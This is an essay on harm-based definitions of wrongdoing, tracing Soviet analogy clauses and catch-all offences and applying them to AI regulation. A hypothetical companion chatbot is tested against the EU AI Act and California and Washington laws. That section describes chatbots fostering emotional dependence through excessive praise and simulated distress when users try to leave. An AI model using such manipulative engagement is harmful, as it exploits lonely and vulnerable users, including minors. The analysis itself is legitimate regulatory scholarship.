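# Material definitions of wrongdoing and the risk of vague harm standards in AI regulation

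## What does it mean to define wrongdoing by harm?

Legal systems define wrongdoing in two main ways. Under a formal definition, an act is wrongful because a law in force forbids it under penalty. Under a material definition, an act is wrongful because of its substance, usually the harm or danger it poses to society. The best-known example of a material definition is the "socially dangerous act" of Soviet criminal law, which for decades let courts punish conduct that no statute named. Harm is now a common standard in artificial intelligence (AI) regulation too. Legislators often cannot foresee what an AI system will do, so they forbid a result, such as "significant harm", without listing the acts that might lead to it. How much discretion this wording gives enforcement officials depends on the harm clause's purpose and the surrounding text.

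### Two kinds of definition, often in one code

Modern criminal codes began with a purely formal definition of crime. The French penal code of 1810 defined crime as whatever the law declared to be one. Hungary adopted this definition in its 1878 code, according to Szemán's (2022) history of "danger to society" in Hungarian criminal law, *Társadalomra veszélyesség megjelenése, alakulása és fogadtatása a magyar büntetőtörvényekben*. The definition protected citizens from punishment for acts that no statute prohibited, but it did not explain why the legislature had forbidden one act and not a similar one.

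The Soviet Russian code of 1922 was the first to use the concept of social danger, the quality that makes an act criminal in substance. An act without it was not a crime, even if it broke the letter of a statute. Szemán traces the theory that later socialist jurists developed. Géza Tokaji, writing in 1976, held that social danger exists before any law and that the law only reacts to it. On that view, every list of crimes lags behind the dangers that exist, and a court that sticks to the list will let some dangerous people go. But this supposed fact of danger was hard to establish. Imre Kertész had argued in 1956 that it varied with the class order, so an act of little danger in a slave-owning state might be grave in a socialist one. A judge would then need a view of what society was and whom it served before deciding whether an act endangered it.

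Several codes combine the two definitions. Hungary's law of 1950 defined a crime as a socially dangerous act for which the law prescribes a punishment, and the Russian code of 1960 also had both elements. In *A Comparison of the Chinese and Soviet Codes of Criminal Law*, Berman, Cohen and Russell (1982) found that China's code of 1979 kept the requirement of social danger but left out the Soviet ban on punishing acts that the code did not expressly prohibit. Article 79 of the Chinese code instead allowed courts to punish an unlisted act under the article on an analogous crime, if the Supreme Court approved.

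If a crime must be both dangerous and prohibited, a court cannot convict someone on a finding of danger alone, and it must acquit if it finds no danger. But if an act only has to be dangerous and resemble something prohibited, a conviction can rest largely on the finding of danger.

The phrase "dangerous to society" is not enough to show how a code defines crime. Vietnam's 2015 code still uses it, though *Dangerous Act(s) to Society*, a commentary on that article, stresses that not every such act is a crime. Many Hungarian scholars now read their own version, without its former party ideology, as the equivalent of the German doctrine of material illegality, under which an act must injure or endanger an interest that the law protects.

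A formal definition does not guarantee precision either. Berman and colleagues point out that the Chinese code of 1979 named a crime of speculation without defining it. On treason, it only set a penalty for whoever "defects to the enemy and turns traitor", while the Russian code listed the acts that counted as treason, including espionage and flight abroad. A court still satisfies the formal definition when it applies a catch-all offence, meaning a named offence so broad that it can cover conduct the legislature did not foresee.

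### Four jobs for a harm clause

A harm clause can do four different jobs, and the risk to the person on the receiving end varies a good deal between them.

A definition based on harm can create liability on its own. Negligence law works this way in ordinary democratic systems. People who injure somebody by failing to take reasonable care may have to pay damages, even though no statute lists the careless acts.

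A harm-based definition of wrongdoing can fill gaps in a criminal code through an analogy clause, which lets a court punish an act no statute names by applying the article on the most similar crime. Giovannetti (1984), in *The Principle of Analogy in Sino-Soviet Criminal Laws*, distinguishes this from interpreting a statute broadly. A judge who stretches the word "theft" still maintains that the defendant stole, whereas a judge who uses analogy convicts while conceding that no article covers the act. Giovannetti also notes that analogy is not limited to dictatorships. Section 1 of Denmark's criminal code, in the 2012 version given in the University of Nottingham's *Nullum crimen sine lege*, allows punishment for acts that a statute covers and for "entirely comparable acts".

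A law can also use a harm filter, a clause that excuses an act or product that meets the formal definition but poses no serious harm, such as Article 14(2) of Russia's current criminal code. According to Kovlagina's *The Small Significance of the Act*, Russian courts applying this article weigh all the circumstances of the act for signs that it neither caused nor threatened significant harm. Nobody goes to prison because of a harm filter, but it can still lead to unequal treatment, as when a judge excuses one petty thief and convicts the next.

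The remaining job is to give an authority residual power, the power to act against conduct or products that comply with every specific rule. For example, a toy may pass every test in the safety regulations but still choke children because of its shape, which nobody thought to test. An inspector with residual power can order shops to stop selling it. The inspector need not blame anyone, since the order can stop future sales without punishing past ones.

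### Open texture and the choice between rules and standards

Words for harm are vague, but all general words are vague to some degree. In a lecture published in 1958 and excerpted in Harvard University's *Legal Theory*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. He said the word "vehicle" has a "core of settled meaning", which includes cars, and a "penumbra of debatable cases", such as roller skates and toy cars.

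Hart developed the idea in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he used the term "open texture" to describe how general words leave their application to some cases unsettled. He attributed the problem to legislators' inability to foresee every combination of facts and to their not having settled their aims for cases they never pictured. For example, legislators who ban vehicles from a park have decided that peace and quiet matter more than driving, but may not have considered whether they matter more than a child's electric toy car. Canons of interpretation can narrow the doubt but cannot remove it, because they too consist of general words. An official therefore has to use discretion to decide the case.

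Ordinary vagueness differs slightly from open texture. "Heavy user" is vague because nobody can say exactly how many hours of daily use make someone a heavy user, even when all the facts are known. Open texture becomes apparent when an unfamiliar case arises. The term comes from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who was concerned with doubts about a word that would arise in extreme, hypothetical circumstances. Thornton, in *Closing In on Open Texture*, warns against stretching Hart's idea to cover Waismann's concerns. Brian Bix goes further in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* (1991), reading Hart's case for discretion mainly as a policy argument rather than a claim about the nature of language.

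The chapter supports Bix at least in part. Hart holds that natural languages are open-textured, but adds that nobody should want a rule so detailed that it settled every case in advance, because it would settle many of them "in the dark". If that is right, the discretion legislators grant is partly their choice and not only a result of language.

Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the 1958 debate, thought Hart had conceded too little. Fuller's counterexample was a military truck that some citizens want to put up in the park as a war memorial. Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller meant it to show that a rule's language can never determine an outcome by itself. If this were entirely true, formal and material definitions would hardly differ, because applying either would always depend on the rule's purpose. But Fuller's claim seems too strong, since a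 software company that reads "cause no significant harm" knows much less about what is forbidden than a bus driver who can tell from the park sign that buses must stay out.

That gap in knowledge is roughly the difference between a rule and a standard. A specification-based rule states in advance, in checkable terms, what people must or must not do. A standard, such as "drive with due care", gets much of its content only when somebody applies it. Hart argued that rules work well where one feature of an act nearly always outweighs the other circumstances. Legislators can forbid killing, instead of relying on a standard like "due respect for human life", because few circumstances change anyone's verdict on a killing.

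Hart described two techniques for regulating conduct whose wrongness depends on the circumstances. Legislators can set a vague standard, such as a "safe system" of work, and withhold sanctions until an agency has specified what it requires in a given industry. Or they can leave people to apply the standard themselves, as in negligence, so that some learn what it required only when a court finds that they broke it. The statute could use the same words in both cases, but only the first technique ensures that they are explained before anyone is penalized.

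### Three tests for arbitrary enforcement

Discretion is not yet arbitrariness. Hart allowed that an official's choice in an unclear case may be neither arbitrary nor irrational. Enforcement becomes arbitrary when it fails any one of three tests:

- Notice: could the person have known, before acting, that the act would count as wrongful?
- Consistency: do officials treat like cases alike?
- Review: can an independent reviewer say that the enforcer was wrong?

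A law can pass one of these tests and fail another. A regulator that fines every firm in an industry on the same unannounced theory is consistent but gives no notice. A speed limit gives clear notice, but the police can still enforce it only against drivers they dislike. Review depends on having a standard to measure the decision against. A judge who can only replace the official's sense of danger with their own provides a useful second opinion but a weak check.

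### A companion chatbot under five laws

A hypothetical company runs a companion chatbot, an application that offers friendship or romance through conversation. The software stores what users confide and answers with warmth and praise. Most users enjoy it, and some feel less lonely. A minority come to depend on it, though nobody at the company planned this. They lose sleep, drop their friends and panic when an update changes how the chatbot behaves.

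The case is invented, but it is built from real elements. In *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) describe how companion chatbots have reportedly eased loneliness, and how users were distressed after companies changed or removed features. They also observe that training on users' feedback can make a chatbot appear more empathetic, which makes it harder to hold the developer alone responsible.

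Suppose the law punishes any socially dangerous act and requires nothing more. Hungary's 1950 law defined such acts as those that injure or endanger the state, social or economic order, or the person or rights of citizens. Two Hungarian commentators of the 1960s, whom Szemán cites, broke endangerment into three parts. Some change must be likely, the change must be bad for society, and the conduct must be what makes it likely. The chatbot arguably fits. Yet the definition doesn't specify how many users must become dependent before private misfortune becomes a danger to society, or whether relief for lonely users counts in the chatbot's favor. It also leaves unclear whether the crime would be building the product, selling it or failing to switch it off. The company could hardly have known whether it was breaking the law. A prosecutor could ignore a video game that hooks just as many people,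 and an appeal court would have little besides its own view of danger with which to correct the trial court's.

An analogy clause narrows the inquiry somewhat, because the court must name a similar crime. It might compare dependence to the supply of drugs, or simulated affection to fraud. The Chinese code of 1979 also had a provision on swindling by sorcerers and witches, which a court might conceivably extend to a machine that professes love. These crimes carry different penalties, and similarity alone does not settle which one the court should apply. The prosecution would probably fail under the Danish wording, since none of these crimes looks "entirely comparable". Requiring approval by a supreme court, as in China, would help with consistency and add a layer of review, but the company would still have no advance notice of which crime its conduct fell under.

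The European Union's AI Act has a narrower clause. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if these have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must also appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

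The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, give the company some warning. They include the example of a companionship application that makes users emotionally dependent and potentially causes significant harms such as suicidal behaviour. They leave open whether dependence is enough without such grave harm. The Act does not define "significant harm". The Commission lists factors to weigh case by case, including severity, cumulative effects, scale, the vulnerability of those affected, and how lasting or reversible the harm is. The ban does not require intent to harm, but it excludes incidental manipulation if the provider took appropriate precautions. The Commission also wants the ban read narrowly, because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

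Teo and colleagues see a deeper mismatch between the provision and dependence. The provision centers on a distorted decision, but dependence grows through a relationship over months, often without a single identifiable decision or an easily traceable cause. They also doubt that a flat prohibition can be based on individual experiences that vary so widely.

Consistent enforcement is also uncertain. National authorities enforce the ban, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the landscape as highly fragmented. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are non-binding. For cross-border cases, there is a procedure in which the Commission itself decides. The clause is easier to review than social danger, because a court could check the regulator's reasoning element by element.

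California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), also known as SB 243, requires specific features. Operators must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Most of these requirements are easy to check, but an operator can meet them all and still keep every dependent user, because the statute has no provision on dependence as such. The disclosures may not help much either because, as Teo and colleagues observe, people bond with chatbots they know to be artificial. The statute also still includes some standards, such as "reasonable measures" against sexually explicit material for minors.

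Washington's law addresses dependence directly, though only for minors. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. The bill text, Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225*, requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques". Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* lists examples, including excessive praise, simulated distress when the user tries to leave, and outputs "designed to promote" emotional dependence. A lawyer could confidently advise the company to remove messages that make a departing teenager feel guilty, but would find it harder to say when praise becomes excessive or whether dependence that nobody designed counts. The list is also non-exhaustive, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*, so a plaintiff may argue that the law covers a technique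 the legislature never mentioned.

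## How did Soviet courts punish acts that no statute named?

Soviet courts had two ways to punish acts that no statute named. Between 1917 and 1922 there was no Soviet criminal code, and judges decided what was criminal by their own sense of socialist justice. The 1922 code gave them a narrower power, an analogy clause, which let them punish an unlisted act under the article for the most similar crime. The clause lasted until 1958. All of this law used the phrase "socially dangerous", sometimes for an act and sometimes for a person. The difference mattered because other provisions let courts act against people they considered dangerous, sometimes without any proven crime.

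### Courts without a code, 1917–1922

Within weeks of taking power, the Bolshevik government abolished the existing courts and set up local ones with elected judges. Its decree on courts, dated 22 November 1917 (5 December in the Gregorian calendar), let these judges use a law of the overthrown governments only if the revolution had not abolished it and it did not conflict with "revolutionary conscience and revolutionary legal consciousness".

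*Model of the Soviet criminal law codification* (Trikoz, 2022) describes a further decree, of 30 November 1918, which obliged judges to follow their "socialist legal consciousness" wherever Soviet law was missing or incomplete. Soviet law then covered very few crimes. The new government had issued decrees against bribery, speculation and sabotage, but none that named murder. A decree could also create a crime without defining it. The Decree on Land declared any damage to confiscated estates a grave offence, but did not list the elements of the offence or set a penalty. The jurist G. M. Portugalov argued in 1922 that legal consciousness was the only source of law in Soviet Russia, and that decrees were just guidance on how to apply it.

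Courts punished murder and theft even though no statute named them. Some of their other decisions were harder to predict. One court treated an antisemitic act as a crime and ordered the offender to attend social science classes and bring back a certificate. Others convicted people for sniffing cocaine, which nobody had punished before. The sentences in these cases were mild, and the judges often took the offender's hard life into account. Courts were much less lenient with political crimes. Dmitry Kursky, the people's commissar (minister) of justice, reported in 1919 that Moscow's people's courts never granted probation for crimes against the government, though courts often granted it to thieves. Revolutionary tribunals, the special courts for political crimes, had even more freedom, because a decree of April 1919 put no limit on the punishments they could choose.

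In December 1919 the People's Commissariat of Justice issued the Guidelines on Criminal Law, a set of 27 articles that bound all courts. They set out general principles and defined a crime as a breach of the order of social relations that criminal law protects, but they did not list any crimes. Trikoz classes this definition as formal, but it does not seem formal in the sense used here, since a judge could not look up which breaches the law forbade. Courts also had to consider whether the offender belonged to the propertied classes and acted to win back their privileges, or was poor and hungry. According to Trikoz, about half of the officials who had to answer such questions had only a primary education.

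### The Wipper case

In September 1919 the Moscow Revolutionary Tribunal tried Oscar Wipper, a former tsarist prosecutor who in 1913 had prosecuted Beilis, a Jewish man accused of killing a boy for ritual purposes. There was little evidence, part of the press was openly antisemitic, and the jury acquitted Beilis. After the revolution Wipper worked for a regional supply committee in Kaluga. He seems to have done the job well. The committee was ready to stand bail for him, and even the prosecutor at his trial conceded that he had been a good civil servant.

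The tribunal convicted Wipper of helping to rig the Beilis trial and of stirring up hatred between groups of working people with his speech there. But in his closing speech, the prosecutor, Nikolai Krylenko, also argued from what Wipper might do in the future. General Denikin's White army was then advancing on Moscow, and Krylenko asked the tribunal to imagine that Wipper lived in Kharkov and that Denikin arrived there. Krylenko said Wipper would become a prosecutor again, with communists in the dock. He said there was no place for such a man at liberty and asked for the death penalty. The tribunal found that Wipper had not behaved as an active enemy of the regime and sentenced him to prison "until the final establishment of communism". The authorities apparently executed him in 1920.

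It is unclear whether Wipper was punished for the 1913 trial or for the danger he posed. If it was for the trial, the tribunal applied the new regime's standards to work he had done as an official of the old one. If it was for the danger, the trial was only evidence of his character, and he had no real way to answer the story about Denikin. His good record since the revolution did not help, because Krylenko argued that he might change sides. The sentence fits the second reading better, because it had no fixed length and would end only when there was no longer a revolution to endanger.

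Both features of the case reappeared in later Soviet law. Three months later, the Guidelines included imprisonment until a specified event in their list of punishments. The 1922 code then made it a crime, punishable by death, to have taken an active part in the struggle against the revolutionary movement while holding a responsible post under the tsar. Someone like Wipper could then have been charged under a specific article, although for acts committed years before it was written.

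### The codes of 1922 and 1926

Some Soviet lawyers did not want a list of crimes. A 1920 draft from the Commissariat of Justice contained only "generic" crimes, each described in a sentence or so, with no penalties. Its provision on theft was little more than a statement that stealing is punished. Trikoz observes that such a system would in effect have legalized analogy in all cases. When the Central Executive Committee, then the legislature, debated a fuller draft in May 1922, some participants still opposed codification in principle and wanted judges to keep relying on their revolutionary conscience.

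The criminal code of the Russian republic (the RSFSR), which took effect on 1 June 1922, had 227 articles that named crimes and set penalties. But the English text, *First Soviet Criminal Code* (1922), shows clear traces of the earlier practice. Article 6 defines a crime as any socially dangerous act or omission that "threatens the foundations of the Soviet structure" or the legal order of the workers' and peasants' government. This is a material definition with no formal element, meaning that it does not require a statute to prohibit the act. Judges were to fix punishments by their "socialistic conception of law" as well as by the articles of the code. For acts the code did not name, Article 10, the analogy clause, told courts to apply the articles on crimes "most closely approximating, in gravity and in kind" the one committed.

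A named offence could be nearly as open as the analogy clause. Article 57, on counter-revolutionary crime, covered any act intended to overthrow, undermine or weaken Soviet power. The 1925 English edition has a second paragraph that adds acts without that aim if the person knew the acts endangered the "fundamental political or economic conquests" of the revolution. A prosecutor who could charge an offence this broad would not often have needed an analogy.

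The RSFSR adopted a new code in 1926, after the Soviet Union was formed, and the other republics copied it with few changes. The fullest English account is Gsovski's in *Government, Law and Courts Behind the Iron Curtain*, a 1955 survey for the International Commission of Jurists that is openly hostile to the Soviet system but quotes the articles at length. Article 6 kept the material definition. Article 16 kept the analogy clause, which told courts to apply the sections on "crimes of the kind closely resembling the act". This wording omits the requirement that the two crimes also be similar in gravity.

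The 1926 code also used harm to exclude some acts from punishment. A note to Article 6 provided that an act was no crime if it was trivial and had no harmful consequences, even if it matched an article exactly. Under Article 8, a court could not apply any penalty if the act had stopped being dangerous by the time of the trial, whether because the criminal law had changed or through "the mere fact of a change in the social or political situation". The same was true if the court no longer considered the offender dangerous. Gsovski points out that a person could therefore be innocent even after committing an act the code listed, just as they could be guilty of an act it did not list.

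### How a conviction by analogy worked

A court that wanted to convict by analogy had to go through four steps:

1. It established that no article in the Special Part of the code, the part that lists individual crimes, covered the act.
2. It found that the act was socially dangerous within the meaning of Article 6. If the act was harmless, the case ended here.
3. It looked for the article on the most similar crime.
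4. It chose a sentence within the limits of that article. The general rules of the code still applied, so the defendant must have acted intentionally or negligently.

Durmanov (1967), in *Советский уголовный закон*, a Moscow University treatise on Soviet criminal statutes, stresses that courts could not simply invent crimes this way, because the code had to cover the general features of the act, even if not directly. This was a real constraint compared with the years before 1922. How much it protected a defendant depended largely on the third step, because the penalties in the code varied widely. Gsovski counted about 70 crimes that carried the death penalty.

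In Durmanov's clearest example, the criminal code's article on transport workers who broke operating rules covered only railways and water transport, though motor vehicles were common by 1950. On 15 September 1950, the full Supreme Court of the USSR directed lower courts to apply the article also to motor transport workers who broke traffic rules and caused injuries or other grave consequences.

No article mentioned these drivers, but their conduct was plainly dangerous, and the rules for train crews and boatmen were the nearest match. This is probably about as sympathetic a use of analogy as one could find, since a lorry driver who runs someone over has done much the same thing as a careless engine driver. The lorry driver also could not claim to have thought that reckless driving was acceptable.

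Still, it is less clear that the code had a gap to fill. Article 139 already punished negligent killing, by drivers or anyone else, with up to three years in prison. For a driver who had killed somebody, the ruling decided which article, and so which range of penalties, applied, not whether the act was a crime. A driver who looked up the law in 1949 would have found the article on negligent killing and had no reason to read the one on railways.

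A count of convictions under Article 16 would leave out the drivers, because the Supreme Court did not cite the article in its 1950 ruling. The court presented the result as an ordinary application of the transport article, and Durmanov identified it as an analogy. Durmanov may well be right that courts rarely cited Article 16 in the years before its abolition, but they may have used analogy more often than the citations show.

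Interpreting a statute could also come close to punishing acts it did not name. A decree of 1940 punished factory managers for releasing substandard goods. In 1949 the Supreme Court ruled that "release" included goods that had passed inspection and were ready for dispatch, even if they had not left the warehouse. Durmanov accepts that this was interpretation, because the court was explaining a word in the decree, but doubts that it was right. A manager who noticed the defects at that stage could still have stopped the delivery, but under the ruling the offence was already complete.

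Soviet courts sometimes used analogy to punish acts before the legislature added articles on them. According to Durmanov, these acts included the use of forged documents, the malicious non-payment of child support or alimony, and "economic counter-revolution". This is perhaps the best practical argument for the analogy clause, since it let the law respond to a new problem within months. But it disadvantaged the people convicted before an article existed. Giovannetti notes that analogy often goes together with the retroactive application of law. The first person convicted of using forged papers learned at trial which rule applied to them, although later defendants could have heard about that case.

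### What the codes took from Enrico Ferri

Marxism offered the drafters some general ideas about crime, mainly that law serves a ruling class and that circumstances determine behaviour, but not enough to write a code. Gsovski argues that they therefore turned to the most radical break from traditional criminal law they could find, the positivist criminology of the Italian Enrico Ferri. Positivists treated crime as a product of social and physical conditions and saw little use in the idea of moral guilt. In their view, the state should protect society with measures suited to how dangerous each offender was, rather than seek retribution.

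These ideas were familiar in Russia before the revolution. A. A. Zhizhilenko told a meeting of Russian criminal lawyers in 1911 that punishment responds to an act, while a measure of social defence responds to a person's dangerousness. He thought a state could use both. But the theory is hard to limit once a legislature adopts it because, as Gsovski points out, a truly protective measure ought to apply to every dangerous person, including those who are not guilty of anything and those who have not yet acted.

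The 1926 code changed the vocabulary of criminal law much more than its substance. It replaced "crime" with "socially dangerous act" and "punishment" with "measure of social defense". These measures included prison, confiscation and shooting, and Article 10 still required intent or negligence before a court could impose them. The Soviet writer Staroselsky mocked the result in 1927: "Guilt is abolished, but we recognize criminal intent and negligence".

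Ferri was delighted with the code at first. Grzybowski (1960), in *Main Trends in the Soviet Reform of Criminal Law*, thinks the code's wording misled him. Ferri had seen only the general part, and a Soviet delegate to a 1926 congress had assured him that the drafters had used his 1921 draft code. But Ferri thought the degree of danger depended on the offender's psychology, and he wanted strict definitions of offences. He objected to the analogy clause in the same article in which he praised the rest of the code.

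Grzybowski traces the analogy clause to Article 151 of the tsarist code of 1845, which required courts to punish unlisted criminal acts with the penalty for the crimes "most similar" in importance or kind. Soviet lawyers presented almost the same rule as an innovation of the new order. Ferri's influence therefore seems real in the provisions on dangerous persons but weak in the analogy clause. Soviet jurists soon disowned him, partly because he publicly supported Italian fascism, and by 1937 the official view was that the whole positivist trend had been a subversive distortion of Soviet law.

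### Limits on analogy, and a way around them

On 8 June 1922, a week after the code took effect, the Commissariat of Justice instructed courts in a circular to use analogy only in exceptional cases, where the act posed a clear and serious danger to the new order.

A. Estrin, a Moscow prosecutor, proposed another limit in an article published that year. He argued that courts should distinguish a gap in the code from a deliberate omission. The Central Executive Committee had struck several offences out of the draft, including making threats, appearing drunk in public and drinking in the street. A court that punished public drunkenness by analogy would therefore be overruling the legislature. Trikoz lists other conduct, such as speeding and smoking in the wrong place, that the drafters left out because they considered it a matter for administrative penalties.

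Estrin's distinction is sensible, but it would have been difficult to apply. The code omitted both acts its drafters had rejected and acts they had never considered. Judges, and citizens who wanted to know whether an act was safe, needed to know the drafting history to tell them apart. The circular's instruction to use analogy rarely may have worked. P. I. Lublinsky wrote in 1924 that most judges were cautious with the clause, and that they found it harder to correct the legislature's mistakes than to decide cases with no code at all. But the instruction did not specify which acts were exceptional. Article 16 of the 1926 code contains neither limit.

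Article 49 of the 1922 code also let courts exile people for up to three years without finding a similar crime, if the court considered them dangerous because of their criminal activity or their connections with criminal circles. In 1922 I. V. Slavin warned that punishing people for a dangerous condition would harm legality, but he maintained that the code did not do this. On 6 June 1923, however, the Commissariat of Justice, which had urged restraint a year earlier, told courts in Circular No. 118 that they could find a person dangerous even if the prosecution had failed to prove the charge, as long as the circumstances of the case, the person's past or their connections convinced the court.

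Article 49 departed further from ordinary criminal law than analogy did. A defendant charged by analogy could deny the act or argue that it was harmless, but under Article 49 a defendant could be exiled even after a successful defence. In 1923 the legislature extended the same thinking to preparation for crime. Courts could previously punish preparation only if it was a crime in itself, but an amendment let them apply measures of social defence to anyone they considered dangerous who was preparing a crime.

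Exile may not have protected anyone. B. S. Utevsky, who worked at the state institute for the study of crime, complained in 1926 that the provinces were just exchanging their dangerous criminals with one another.

For a few years the law also tied danger to class. The all-Union Basic Principles of 1924 made past or present ties to the exploiting classes an aggravating circumstance and being a worker or a working peasant a mitigating one. The legislature dropped both in 1927, but Article 7 of the 1926 code still allowed measures against people who were a danger because of their past activities or their "connections with criminal elements". The Supreme Court did not rule until July 1946 that courts could not penalize someone they had not found guilty of a crime. By then the Special Board of the NKVD, the interior commissariat, had been able for over a decade to exile or confine "socially dangerous"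 people without a court.

### The case for analogy and the case against it

Defenders of the clause usually made modest claims for it. Kursky told the legislature in May 1922 that a new code could not foresee every crime, especially those that might appear in future. M. M. Isaev, one of the leading criminal lawyers of the 1920s, called the clause a purely technical provision that made up for the defects of a first attempt. Lublinsky wanted it removed after the transition. This defence had some merit, because the drafters were writing in a hurry for a society without precedent. Kursky said the commission worked on the text at night.

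Some of the clause's supporters went further. Grzybowski reports that Kursky himself and Krylenko, who also became commissar of justice, believed a revolutionary state could do without strict definitions altogether. They thought the code should describe typical crimes and leave courts to deal with everything else by analogy, so they saw its incompleteness as a merit. Gsovski quotes Krylenko as saying that the Soviet rulers did not want "their own hands bound" by a code.

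If the analogy clause existed to fill gaps in an unfinished code, it should have disappeared as the code became more complete. The legislature could have removed it in 1926, after four years of experience, but kept it for another 32 years. That counts against the modest defence as an explanation of the clause's survival, though the defence may well explain why many lawyers accepted the clause in 1922. Durmanov, who thinks analogy was absolutely necessary in the first decades, also says that some other socialist states managed without it because they could learn from Soviet experience, but by the late 1930s Soviet legislators had that experience too.

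Durmanov also offers a theoretical defence. Under a purely formal definition of crime, he argues, analogy is bound to be arbitrary, because a judge can compare only the outward features of two acts. A material definition also requires the act to be socially dangerous, so harmless acts that resemble crimes go unpunished. This argument has some force, but Durmanov concedes that judges often decided subjectively both whether an unlisted act was socially dangerous and which crime it resembled. If so, the second judgment does little to check the first, because a judge who is already convinced that an act was dangerous will probably find a crime that looks similar.

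Open criticism of the analogy clause became possible in the late 1930s, for reasons that had little to do with its merits. Stalin's purge removed Krylenko and Evgeny Pashukanis, whom Grzybowski calls the standard bearers of legal nihilism, and discredited their theories. The 1936 constitution encouraged lawyers to ask for more stable laws. Nazi Germany had also adopted an analogy clause, which made it awkward to keep praising the Soviet one as a model of socialist law. Ivan Goliakov, the first president of the USSR Supreme Court, insisted on the clause's removal. It stayed because Andrey Vyshinsky, then the dominant figure in Soviet law, still considered it useful, though its defenders now described it as a necessity rather than an achievement.

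### Abolition in 1958

Reform came only after Stalin and Vyshinsky had died. Lityński (2009), in *O Podstawach ustawodawstwa karnego ZSRR z 1958 r. oraz o kodeksie karnym*, dates the substantial work on it to after the Communist Party's Twentieth Congress in February 1956. On 25 December 1958 the Supreme Soviet passed new Basic Principles of criminal legislation for the whole Union. Article 3 limited criminal responsibility to people who had intentionally or negligently committed a socially dangerous act "specified by the criminal statute". Grzybowski saw the end of analogy as the central issue of the reform and thought it affected the whole relationship between the state and the individual. But he cautioned that loosely defined offences can have much the same effect as an analogy clause.

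The republics enacted new codes between 1959 and 1961, the RSFSR in 1960. Article 7 of the RSFSR code kept social danger in the definition of crime but added the missing formal element, a requirement that the Special Part provide for the act. Durmanov notes that this was more specific than the Basic Principles, which required only that the criminal law provide for it. Under the old codes, a lawyer could have argued that the law did provide for unlisted acts, since the analogy clause in the General Part was itself law. Article 7's wording ruled out that argument. Durmanov also wanted to put the rule in the constitution, along with a requirement that the criminal statute be in force when the act was committed.

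Courts continued to interpret statutes broadly. In March 1963 the Supreme Court of the RSFSR held that the new code's article on motor transport workers also covered people driving tractors and road-building machines on public roads. The decision looks much like the one from 1950. But a defence lawyer could now argue that a tractor driver was not a motor transport worker, and a court that agreed could no longer convict the driver under that article anyway.

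## Did the wording cause the repression?

The analogy clause was in force during the Great Terror and Stalin's last years, so its loose wording may have helped cause Soviet repression. The rival institutional explanation is that nobody could stop the people who decided whom to punish, and that they would have found a legal form for their decisions under any wording of the codes.

If wording was the main cause, much of the repression should have relied on the vague clauses, precise laws should have done less harm, and countries with similar clauses should have had similar repression. If institutions were the main cause, the same wording should have led to very different results depending on who applied it. The evidence mostly supports the institutional explanation, though vague wording seems to have made some abuses easier.

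### How much went through the analogy clause?

There seems to be no reliable count of convictions by analogy, partly because courts did not always cite the clause. But the political scientist Peter Solomon, in *Criminalization and Decriminalization in Soviet Criminal Policy, 1917-1941*, found that home brewing (29.7%) and timber poaching (24%) made up more than half of all convictions in the Russian republic in 1924. The law named both of these petty offences. The remaining convictions covered all other crimes, including murder, theft and brawling, so analogy was probably a modest part of the courts' ordinary work that year.

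Many of these cases were still harsh. Legislators had made distilling for personal use a crime at the end of 1922, and the police arrested so many peasants that in 1923 courts were getting through only half of their cases each quarter. A party commission that visited Moscow's prisons that year found that a large proportion of the accused brewers were poor peasants who had distilled out of need, and that nearly half were still waiting for a trial. The harm came from a broad ban, a police campaign and overloaded courts, and vague wording had little to do with it.

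Political prosecutors probably had little need for analogy either, because Article 58 of the 1926 code, on counter-revolutionary crimes, gave them catch-all offences. According to *Soviet Criminal Law in the Eyes of a Gulag Prisoner*, the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who spent eight years in the camps, stressed the article's importance in authorizing the terror. Gsovski calls the analogy clause a general invitation to arbitrariness, and the code's definitions of individual crimes "a more definite invitation".

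Officials could turn an ordinary case into a political one by changing the charge. *Soviet Criminal Justice and the Great Terror* (Solomon, 1987) cites a panel in the Smolensk region that reviewed 883 ordinary cases in September and October 1937 and reclassified 105 of them as political. In the summer of 1938, prosecutors in the Donbass coal region blamed a mine fire on a "right-Trotskyite" group of officials. The code already named sabotage as a crime, so a court that accepted this story did not have to look for the most similar crime.

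Repealing the analogy clause in 1936, before the terror began, would probably have saved few people. But this only partly rules out vague wording as a cause of the repression, because a catch-all offence is vague too. Cases where the laws were precise are a better test of whether wording mattered.

### Precise laws and mass punishment

A decree of 4 June 1947 punished theft of state property with at least seven years in a camp, and theft from collective farms with at least five. Gregory points out in *Reasoning with Stalin on Zero Tolerance* that the decree left little or nothing to interpret. The authorities prosecuted half a million people under it in the remaining seven months of 1947, and courts convicted about a quarter of a million in each of the next two years. One port worker got ten years for stealing two kilograms of wheat, and a wounded veteran got seven years for stealing seven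 packs of cigarettes.

The decree did fairly well on two of the three tests for arbitrary enforcement. People could know theft was a crime, and courts mostly treated similar cases alike, since only 6% of those sentenced got less than five years. Most of the inconsistency came from judges who tried to be merciful, and the justice ministry complained to Stalin about them.

In April 1951 the country's three most senior justice officials (the minister of justice, the chief prosecutor and the chairman of the Supreme Court) jointly asked Stalin to let courts give one-year sentences for a first petty theft. Gregory found no further record of their draft, and the long sentences continued. The officials could correct individual sentences but not change the policy.

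A vaguer law might have been more lenient here. The criminal code's harm filter could easily have exempted a student's theft of two kilograms of potatoes from a school plot, but the Supreme Court had told judges in August 1947 to apply the exact penalties in the decree.

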